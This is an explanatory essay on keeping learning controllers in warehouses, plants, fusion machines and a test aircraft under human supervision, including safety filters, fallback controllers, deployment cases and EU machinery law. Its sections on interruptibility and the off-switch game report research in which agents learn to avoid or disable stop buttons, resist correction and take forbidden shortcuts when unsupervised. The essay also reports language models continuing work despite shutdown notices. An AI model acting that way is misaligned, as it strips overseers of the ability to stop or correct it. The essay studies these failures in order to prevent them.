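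Suppose the site manager raises the speed limit to 2 m/s, and a fully loaded vehicle brakes at 1 m/s². Its sensors and brakes take 0.5 seconds to react, during which it travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre. Braking takes another 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. It therefore needs 3 metres to stop, and the shield blocks any action that would leave less room, however carefully the vehicle has driven before. If a pallet stands 3.1 metres ahead, driving on at full speed for another tenth of a second would leave only 2.9 metres, so the vehicle has to slow down now.

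The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions about braking and about how people move. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop. If it has only 3 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. A picker who walks towards the vehicle at 2 m/s covers 5 metres in the 2.5 seconds it needs to stop on a dry floor, so the shield would have to keep 8 metres free.

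Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers seldom know the relevant dynamics as precisely as most shields assume. Their shield accepts a range of possible probabilities for what happens next and requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability even in the worst case within that range. They prove that the shield admits all policies that are safe in this sense and no others, so it is no stricter than necessary. Engineers can estimate the range from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

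A wide range makes a shield more restrictive. A vehicle that must keep 8 metres free at full speed will move slowly through a busy aisle, and the manager may be tempted to relax the rule. Shields also take a lot of work to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* notes that they are rarely used in reinforcement learning research, partly because it takes considerable expertise to reduce the real environment to a simpler model without losing the safety guarantee.

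Shields work well with continued learning because the same rule applies to every later version of a policy, provided that learning cannot alter the shield, its model or its sensors. A shield with a two-metre rule would have stopped version B from creeping closer to the pickers, but not from learning to pass everyone at exactly two metres and full speed. A shield can enforce stopping distances, speed limits and closed areas, but it can give a nervous new employee more room only if somebody has written that rule and the sensors can identify who is new.

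### Barrier functions

Shields are easiest to compute for a limited list of states and actions. For speeds and steering angles, which vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive where the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may choose only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so that *h* can shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

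For example, let *h* be the distance to a stationary person minus 1 metre, and let α be 0.5 per second. The vehicle may then approach at no more than 0.5*h*, which allows 2 m/s at a distance of 5 metres, 1 m/s at 3 metres and 0 m/s at 1 metre. It never has to brake harder than 1 m/s². A safety filter replaces any proposed action that breaks this limit with the nearest permitted one. At 3 metres, it cuts a proposed speed of 2 m/s to 1 m/s but leaves 0.8 m/s unchanged. If the model and the measurements are right and a permitted action always exists, a vehicle that starts more than 1 metre away never comes closer than 1 metre. This calculation assumes that the vehicle reacts instantly, so the half-second delay would require a further margin.

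Filters can change what a policy learns. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation to steer past obstacles to a goal, then tested each in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained behind a filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of layouts with the filter on, but in only 38.7 per cent with it off. A policy trained without any safety measure succeeded in 51.4 per cent. The filtered policy had apparently come to depend on the corrections. When training also penalised the policy for proposals that the filter had to correct, it succeeded in 99.0 per cent of layouts with the filter and 92.7 per cent without.

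They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot this way and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. They left the filter out partly because noisy estimates of a real robot's state make filters hard to use. That may be reasonable for a robot on test stairs, but it would be a mistake among pickers. Removing the filter in the simulated task raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, and a limit that exists only in the network's weights may disappear when the network is trained again.

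A filter can also cause new problems. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists endless loops, unbounded paths and unintended resting points. A vehicle might stop in front of a pillar because its policy keeps steering towards the goal behind it and the filter keeps preventing that. In simulated obstacle courses, Chen and colleagues removed such resting points by optimising the controller and filter together, though only for systems with linear dynamics. A stopped vehicle is usually safe, but it can block an emergency exit, and *h* does not measure that danger.

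### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they do not trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. In the warehouse, the safe controller might only brake in a straight line. Several times a second, the monitor would check whether braking could still prevent a collision if the learned policy stayed in control until the next check. If not, the monitor would switch to the safe controller. A shield, by contrast, normally leaves the policy in control and lets it choose among the actions the shield has not blocked.

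The guarantee covers the safe controller's region of attraction, the states from which engineers have proved that it can recover. If they can prove recovery only from a small region, the monitor must switch to the safe controller early, and the learned policy is seldom in control. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by preparing several safe controllers and calculating, during operation, the region that suits the current conditions. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving. They note that filters do not depend on such regions, but need continual optimisation and can make a machine switch rapidly back and forth between actions.

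Simplex can be used with a policy that keeps learning because the proof covers the safe controller and the monitor, and holds whatever the learned policy does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to pre-release testing and verification.

A fallback controller can reflect only the reasons its designers had when they decided what counts as recovery. Stopping seems an obvious choice for a warehouse vehicle unless it would make the vehicle drop its load or block an exit. The designers need to decide in advance what the vehicle should do in such cases, because the simple fallback controller will not evaluate them.

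### Correction by people during training

A person can take over a robot's controls to show it things that are hard to state as a rule, such as how to fold a towel neatly. The policy trains on the real robot while an operator watches. When she sees a failure coming, she guides the robot with a hand controller, and the algorithm uses her movements to improve the policy. This matters most where mistakes take a lot of time and work to deal with. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a robot hand with 16 independently controlled movements, for which each exploratory mistake uses up robot time, requires a reset and takes staff attention. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator can also trigger an emergency reset, which counts as a failure and keeps the policy from learning from hazardous states.

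*UniIntervene* (2026) reports tests on a UR7e robot arm with five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module. Average success was 8.6 per cent higher than with HiL-SERL, an established method, and human interventions fell by 57 per cent because an automated agent did some of the intervening. The later *UniIntervene++* (2026) adjusts the timing of these interventions as the policy improves and keeps human override as a separate safety layer.

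A drop in interventions measures the labour saved, not the operator's control. An automated agent represents the operator's reasons only as well as it has learned them, so it is sensible to keep her override separate. The operator's own corrections may also be poor, so *OHP-RL* (2026) uses them to guide learning rather than as examples to copy. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, cites an experiment in which a mismatch at takeover made the robot's hand jump.

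Human correction can convey reasons that nobody has written down, but it does not guarantee that the policy will apply them in a new situation. In *Parenting* (2019), researchers trained a simulated agent from a person's choices and then removed the supervisor. The policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, but in the other four the agent ran into a wall.

Continued learning can undo what the operator taught if the reward favours different behaviour. People can also accidentally teach the wrong lesson, as the pickers did when they stepped aside for version B.

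### Why a learner may avoid being stopped

A person can stop a machine without explaining why, but if the machine learns from what happens afterwards, being stopped becomes part of its training. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is then worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers most wanted it to bring in the outside boxes.

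Version B could learn something similar. If only some aisles have stop buttons and each stop reduces the number of deliveries, the vehicle will learn to favour the aisles without buttons, even if it has no concept of a button.

Orseau and Armstrong want a learner to end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimate Q(s, a) of what an action is worth. Q-learning moves the estimate towards

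r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where *s′* is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions available there. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where *a′* is the action the machine actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, a forced stop is worth 0, and people stop the robot half the time. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, Q-learning values the step at 10 and Sarsa at about 5, so Sarsa steers the robot away from places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so if, during an interruption, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

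The proofs assume a finite number of states and a learner that repeatedly tries every action in every state, so the robot must sometimes ignore the button. In one schedule, the probability that it obeys is 1 − c/log t after *t* steps. With *c* = 1, it would still ignore about 7 per cent of stop commands after a million steps, which is unacceptable for a vehicle that can crush someone. An engineer should wire the button so that it always works and let the vehicle gain the missing experience in simulation, even though the proof then no longer covers what it learns on site.

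*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents would learn to avoid interruption in a simulated warehouse on a small grid. A corridor to the goal contained a cell where the agent had a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for the rest of the trial. By taking a longer route, it could step on a button that disabled the interruption. An agent trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns from its own current behaviour, learned to use the button. An agent trained with Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, learned to ignore the button, but only after the researchers made it learn from the action it had been forced to take instead of the one it had proposed.

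The results on safe interruptibility leave a large gap for robots. Ding and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used versions of PPO, a policy-gradient method. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every policy-search method can easily be made safely interruptible. Evolution has the same weakness if stopping a vehicle lowers its score for deliveries, because controllers that people seldom manage to stop will then leave more offspring. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners at once, as in a fleet.

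A frozen policy learns nothing from being stopped, so version A avoids the problem unless its training already included interruptions that it could evade.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a learner disregard interruptions as it learns. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed instead that a machine treat them as information about what a person values. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off.

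Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A robot assistant thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, a robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if the action might turn out either good or bad for her.

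The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking immediately has an expected value of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5. Neth points out that the robot may also misunderstand the answer. With these numbers, it should book without asking if it would misread more than about 1.2 per cent of answers. He adds that a machine may not value information at all if it follows a decision rule other than maximising expected utility.

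People's mistakes can also give a robot a reason to stop them from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if people are not fully rational, a robot will preserve its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey showed that even an uncertain robot may resist correction if its initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality are wrong.

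The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has file-deletion code written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the user knows which system she runs. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system but −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely.

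If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So the assistant serves a perfectly rational user better by sometimes running code without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. This matters in a warehouse, where a vehicle's scanner may detect things that the supervisor cannot see on her screen.

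Other researchers have tried to build deference directly into the agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions to guarantee deference in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why the task is hard by proving that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves.

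In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that such arguments need further assumptions to support fears of catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen language models kept working on maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after learning that their next step would shut them down. But another team eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down, so ambiguous instructions seem to explain much of the result.

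A button that cuts the motor's power works regardless of how the network interprets it or what the network has calculated. For the warehouse vehicle, such a button is a much better basis for control than an incentive to defer. But the vehicle can still learn to avoid places where people would press the button.

### Release after review

Engineers developed Simplex partly to update controllers safely while a system was running. A maker can release retrained policies in a similar way. After a named person approves a new frozen version, the maker tries it in one vehicle, with a shield or fallback controller in place, before installing it in the others.

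During the trial, the team should count how often the shield or fallback has to act. Yang and colleagues' policy almost always succeeded with its filter on but steered poorly by itself, and only the number of corrections or a test with the filter off could have revealed this.

Reviewers must also make sure that a policy cannot distinguish a test from ordinary work, as Ofria's self-copying programs could. In another of Leike and colleagues' simulations, the agent took a forbidden short cut and lost points only if a supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut whenever the supervisor was absent. Some of the evidence should therefore come from normal shifts.

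Review guarantees only that somebody has examined a policy and accepted responsibility for it, so its value depends on the tests. But it lets people respond to reasons that nobody had thought of when the vehicle was designed. If the pickers complain that the vehicle frightens them by approaching from behind, the maker can change the reward or add a rule before the next release. Review rules out continuing learning in the strict sense, because version B's driving would change only with each approved release.

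## How is reinforcement learning supervised in working plants and robots?

Plants that use a learned controller usually keep their old one as a backup and let staff switch back to it. The best-documented cases are cooling systems, a chemical plant, experimental fusion machines and a test aircraft. They differ in how much time people have to notice a fault and whether the controller keeps learning while in use.

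### Cooling data centres and buildings

At first, Google used machine learning only to advise the operators of a live data centre. Its networks recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and the operators vetted them and carried them out. Google (2016) reported that cooling took 40 per cent less energy when the recommendations were in use.

Operators complained that carrying out the system's advice took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this works. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of many possible actions. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. The software checks this action against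 limits that the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system then checks it again. If the system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the conventional rules then take over. Google deliberately limited the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller energy savings.

According to the company's own figures, savings rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more data, so retraining evidently continued during use. The 30 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 40, because it measures energy per unit of cooling against a historical baseline. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other sites can save.

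Sources disagree on whether this Google system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source, because it may be a form of predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, say in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to Google's.

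Luo and colleagues give a much fuller account of supervision. Their reinforcement learning controller ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, alternating daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. It used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial building. Trane has products to sell, but the team made the comparison carefully, using only hours with similar weather and cooling demand and leaving out the two hours after each handover.

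The learner chose water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers ran, because the effects of that choice last for hours. The software could guarantee 59 constraints on the learner's actions. It also tried to meet 24 constraints on the results of those actions, such as water temperature, but could not guarantee them. The learner took control only after a building operator flipped a switch. Its control ended automatically if it exceeded a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, and either DeepMind or Trane could end it manually.

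The learner kept learning throughout, and the team retrained its network every day. The learner chose an exploratory action 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times a day at one decision every five minutes. All of these actions had passed the constraint checks.

Turning people's reasons into constraints was difficult. Facility managers could easily judge a particular situation, but they had never had to list everything they wanted to avoid. Some combinations of constraints ruled out every action. Others barred the learner from actions the old controller routinely took, so the team relaxed those constraints.

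One of the learner's successes also shows the risk of relying on a sensor that may be faulty. The managers wanted the water in a shared pipe to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's. The learner therefore set the chiller to 47°F, and the pipe's sensor read 45°F. This was the right setting if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but if the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm even though the pipe's reading met the limit.

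This is the best evidence of tracking in any of these cases, because people corrected the constraints when they didn't match what the managers wanted. Tracing is plausible too, since engineers regularly compared the learner's decisions with the old controller's, though they had to keep doing so because the learner was retrained daily. Google's system has similar safeguards and probably meets both conditions, but the evidence comes from a company's summary.

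### A distillation column and a gas plant

In January 2022 a learned controller took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The weather disturbs the process so much that operators had been setting the valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022), which sells the controller, reported that it ran for 35 days and that "only monitoring was needed". The products met their specifications.

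Yokogawa trained the policy in a simulator. Engineers then checked it against past and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At first, operators entered the policy's proposed valve settings themselves. When the policy took direct control, the plant kept its interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown system.

After almost a year of operation, the plant formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, and said that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The company's later, undated account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. In either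 case, the learning took place in a simulator and people decided when to replace the policy.

In the later account, a member of the plant staff says they received several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked if they could stop the AI. The operators were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The plant could return to normal control at any time, but operators who feel they must ask first have less authority than the safety plan suggests. The staff say operators are now comfortable with the controller.

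The controller appears to track human reasons concerning quality and energy use at the plant, which the controller's designers built into the reward. Tracing was weaker at first because the people watching the column did not understand what the controller was doing, though the engineers who had tested it may have understood.

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated learning agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control acid gas removal. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports a three-phase rollout and says the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact and that operators intervened much less. Both reports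 rely on statements from the companies, which were still evaluating the project, so it is too early to judge tracking or tracing.

A Japanese brewery used the same algorithm only for advice. According to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, the algorithm produced a temperature schedule for fermenting beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set each temperature by hand, and fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336. Both conditions are easy to meet here because an expert had time to reject the plan before it affected the beer.

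### Plasma in fusion experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to supervise a controller's individual actions. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) let one network command all 19 control coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The network, which was trained in a simulator and not updated afterwards, then ran for about a second or less. In one test, its average error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, against a target of 2 centimetres.

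The policy learned limits, such as the maximum coil current, because the simulator ended the run and imposed a large penalty whenever the policy crossed one. Teaching limits this way does not replace a separate check. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), reported improved accuracy, but also reported that learned controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional ones.

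In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) let the learner at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego set only the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. The existing control system worked out the commands for individual coils and beams. The reward favoured high pressure as long as the predicted risk of an instability stayed below a threshold.

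The researchers tried three thresholds, and the most cautious controller failed. Staff had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma from falling into a state that holds heat less well. As the predicted risk rose, the controller called for less power, but the power was already at the minimum, and a large instability followed. The researchers had not included this minimum in training. Adding a limit to a finished policy can therefore be dangerous even when the limit is sensible by itself, because it can block the action that would have prevented an accident.

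In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that they could switch on in the middle of a discharge while leaving a separate fast stabiliser running. They tested it near the end of discharges to avoid disturbing other research. In one discharge with more heating than the reference case, the plasma's centre stayed on target but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

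*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports using a frozen policy in more than ten discharges of a tokamak run by the Chinese energy company ENN. The policy controlled the plasma's height only for set periods, after which the standard controller took over again. In seven discharges, it was about as accurate as the standard controller and used less voltage, but the comparison covers only the first 100 milliseconds after the policy took over. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current fell, and its performance became visibly worse. The standard controller took over again because the set period had ended, not because a check had detected the decline.

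In all these experiments, people exercised control in advance by choosing the targets, the machine's limits and the time of the handover. Tracking seems good when conditions are close to those in training and worse when they aren't. Tracing is easier to satisfy, because the researchers who trained each policy worked closely with those who ran the machine and knew how it might fail.

### The X-62A test aircraft

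The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to test flight software. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported that AI agents from four developers had flown it with a safety pilot on board. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the two pilots on board never had to take over. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports instead that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights took place, high risk and a lack of independent control had historically ruled out machine learning. The X-62A's safety pilots can disengage the AI independently, but did not have to during the dogfights.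 Officials have not disclosed how often the AI beat the human pilot.

Developers update the agents between flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's safety trip system lets them do this using flight data and fly the agent again within hours. That is much faster than a monthly release of warehouse software, and it leaves little time to discover what else the update changed.

Software can intervene before a pilot does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) is a safety analysis for a flight test of a neural-network controller, in which collision-prevention software is the first safeguard and the safety pilot is the last. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A with a safety filter.

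In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) then tested a filter on the real aircraft. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the filter gradually replaces the pilot's commands with a safe backup manoeuvre. In all 14 tests, it kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. But the pilot was human, and a learned policy might approach the limits in ways the pilot did not try.

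Tracing is strong on the X-62A because trained pilots who know the aircraft are on board and share the risk. They can also disengage the AI, which helps the system as a whole track human reasons, but outsiders cannot judge how well the agents track those reasons on their own. The tests were easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

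### How the cases compare

| Case | What the learner controlled | Duration and result | How control passed back | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, from Gamble and Gao | Cooling equipment, within narrowed limits | Nine months; savings rose from 12% to about 30% (company figures) | Automatically after a violation, or by operators at any time | Apparently yes |
| Two chiller plants, from Luo and colleagues | Temperatures, flows and pumps, but not the number of chillers | Three months each; 9% and 13% less energy | Automatically, or by hand | Yes, with daily retraining and exploration |
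| Distillation column, from Yokogawa | Two valves | 35 days, then routine use; 40% less steam (company figure) | Operators stop the AI and return to normal control | No; people install new versions |
| TCV, from Degrave and colleagues | All 19 control coils | About a second or less; accurate shapes | Preset handover; no time for a person to step in | No |
| DIII-D, from Seo and colleagues | Beam power and one aspect of shape | A few seconds; one of three thresholds failed | Existing system carried out the commands throughout | No |
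| EXL-50U, from Xing and colleagues | Plasma height | Up to 0.2 seconds in the example shown; worse as the current fell | Standard controller at a preset time | No |
| X-62A, from Defense News | Flight, including dogfights | 21 flights; no takeover needed | Safety pilots | Updates between flights |

In almost every case, engineers added the learner to a system that already worked without it, so they could give the learner a small task and take the task away again. Only the cooling systems clearly kept learning while in use, and their mistakes develop slowly. A poor experiment in a chiller plant wastes electricity or makes a building too warm for a while, but version B of the warehouse vehicle could crush someone with a single bad action.

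Detailed accounts of robots trained by reinforcement learning come mainly from laboratories. In the *UniIntervene* trials, an operator could take over the robot arm. Yang and colleagues ran their humanoid without its safety filter. Tracing is easy when the people who trained a robot are standing next to it. These trials provide little evidence about tracking in a warehouse, where a vehicle would work for months among pickers who had no part in its design.

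### What the published record leaves out

Companies seldom publish failures or abandoned trials, so the public record can make learned controllers look more successful than they are. Reported trials can also be short. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes experiments of only 1 to 1.5 hours among its real-world deployments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the two chiller trials as field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

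A record without interventions is also weak evidence if it is short. Even if one agent had flown all 21 flights of the X-62A in similar conditions, the chance that a pilot would need to take over on a given flight could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Several agents actually shared the flights, so there is less evidence about each.

Google's and Yokogawa's accounts list their safeguards but omit how often a check rejected an action or the old controller had to take over. Those counts would be useful because two plants could have the same energy savings even if the safeguards acted once a year in one and every night in the other. The second plant would depend far more on its safeguards and on the staff who watch it.

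## What must makers of self-learning machines do under safety law?

Google and Yokogawa chose their own safeguards and decided what to publish about them. Makers who sell machines in the European Union will soon have less choice, because *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It covers industrial machines such as the warehouse vehicle but excludes weapons, which states have discussed separately at the United Nations.

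### Which law applies, and from when?

As of December 2026, new machines still come under a directive from 2006. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (consolidated version, 2026), replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. Machines that makers have placed on the market under the directive by then may stay on sale.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to apply to some machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from almost all of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028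 for AI in regulated products.

The machinery amendment came at short notice and stayed controversial for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that makers benefit because, in principle, they will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The Omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date, so a vehicle sold in spring 2027 must meet the existing rules on self-evolving behaviour but does not have to meet the future rules on human oversight.

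### What may a machine learn?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although its third article defines 38 other terms. It sets three special duties for the control systems of machines that have such behaviour and work with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays safe.
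- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Another requirement, which applies to all control systems but matters even more for those that learn, is that the maker must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A network's weights ought to count as "settings or rules", since otherwise the requirement would not cover most of what a modern machine learns. On that reading, version B of the warehouse vehicle may learn to take corners more smoothly, but not to pass dangerously close to pickers.

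The limit on movement space is easier to enforce, but it doesn't stop version B from drifting towards the pickers inside its permitted aisles. For a learned policy, the duty to keep correction possible probably means that someone must be able to halt learning and restore an earlier version.

The duty to record data has two weaknesses. Makers must keep the data only so that they can show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so this rule gives an injured picker no right to see them. The data also have to be kept for only a year, which is short if the machine's behaviour changes slowly. If version B hurts someone fourteen months after delivery, the records of how it behaved in its first two months may already be gone. Makers must keep a log of safety software uploaded after the sale for five years. A policy that the vehicle learned by itself may not count as an upload, but a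 careful maker would save every learned policy anyway.

Authorities can also ask for the source code of safety software. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as text that humans can understand, but nobody can read a network's behaviour from its weights. Another part of the technical file is more useful. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the maker must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it. This is close to what the tracing condition requires, because it gives people the means to understand what the vehicle can do.

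Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also show operators what it is going to do and why. A vehicle can show its planned path with a light on the floor. Explaining the reason for the plan is much harder if it comes from a neural network, and a made-up explanation would be worse than none.

### What must a supervisor be able to do?

The rules for autonomous mobile machines fit the warehouse vehicle closely. They cover machines that can travel and work without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, they also provide for a remote supervisor who receives information and alerts. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and she must be able to see its movements and working area, directly or through a camera, before doing any of these. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is switched off.

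Version B's supervisor is on the loop, but she does not have to watch all the time, and the machine must perform its safety functions without relying on her. Emergency stops are likewise a backup to other safeguards and may not replace them. This is sensible, because she may have too little time to react.

The machine must instead work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Pickers share the aisles with the vehicle, so it needs the devices, which must detect "any human" it could endanger. A vehicle that had learned to give way only to people in yellow vests would therefore break this rule, even if it had never hit anyone.

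### When must an outside body assess the machine?

Most makers may assess their own machines, declare that they comply and attach the CE mark. But they must use a notified body, an outside organisation designated for such assessments, if a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm this requirement. The preamble to the Machinery Regulation justifies the stricter procedure on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected.

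A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Suppose version B's network steers the vehicle, while a separate scanner with conventional software stops it whenever a person comes too close. The maker can probably assess this vehicle itself, because no learning system protects the pickers. If the network itself has to recognise people, a notified body must assess the network but need not assess the rest of the vehicle.

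This gives makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions and to put a fixed shield around the learned part. It also gives them a reason to describe a network as only steering the machine, even when people's safety partly depends on how it steers. The maker writes the risk assessment, so the maker is the first to judge whether safety depends on the network.

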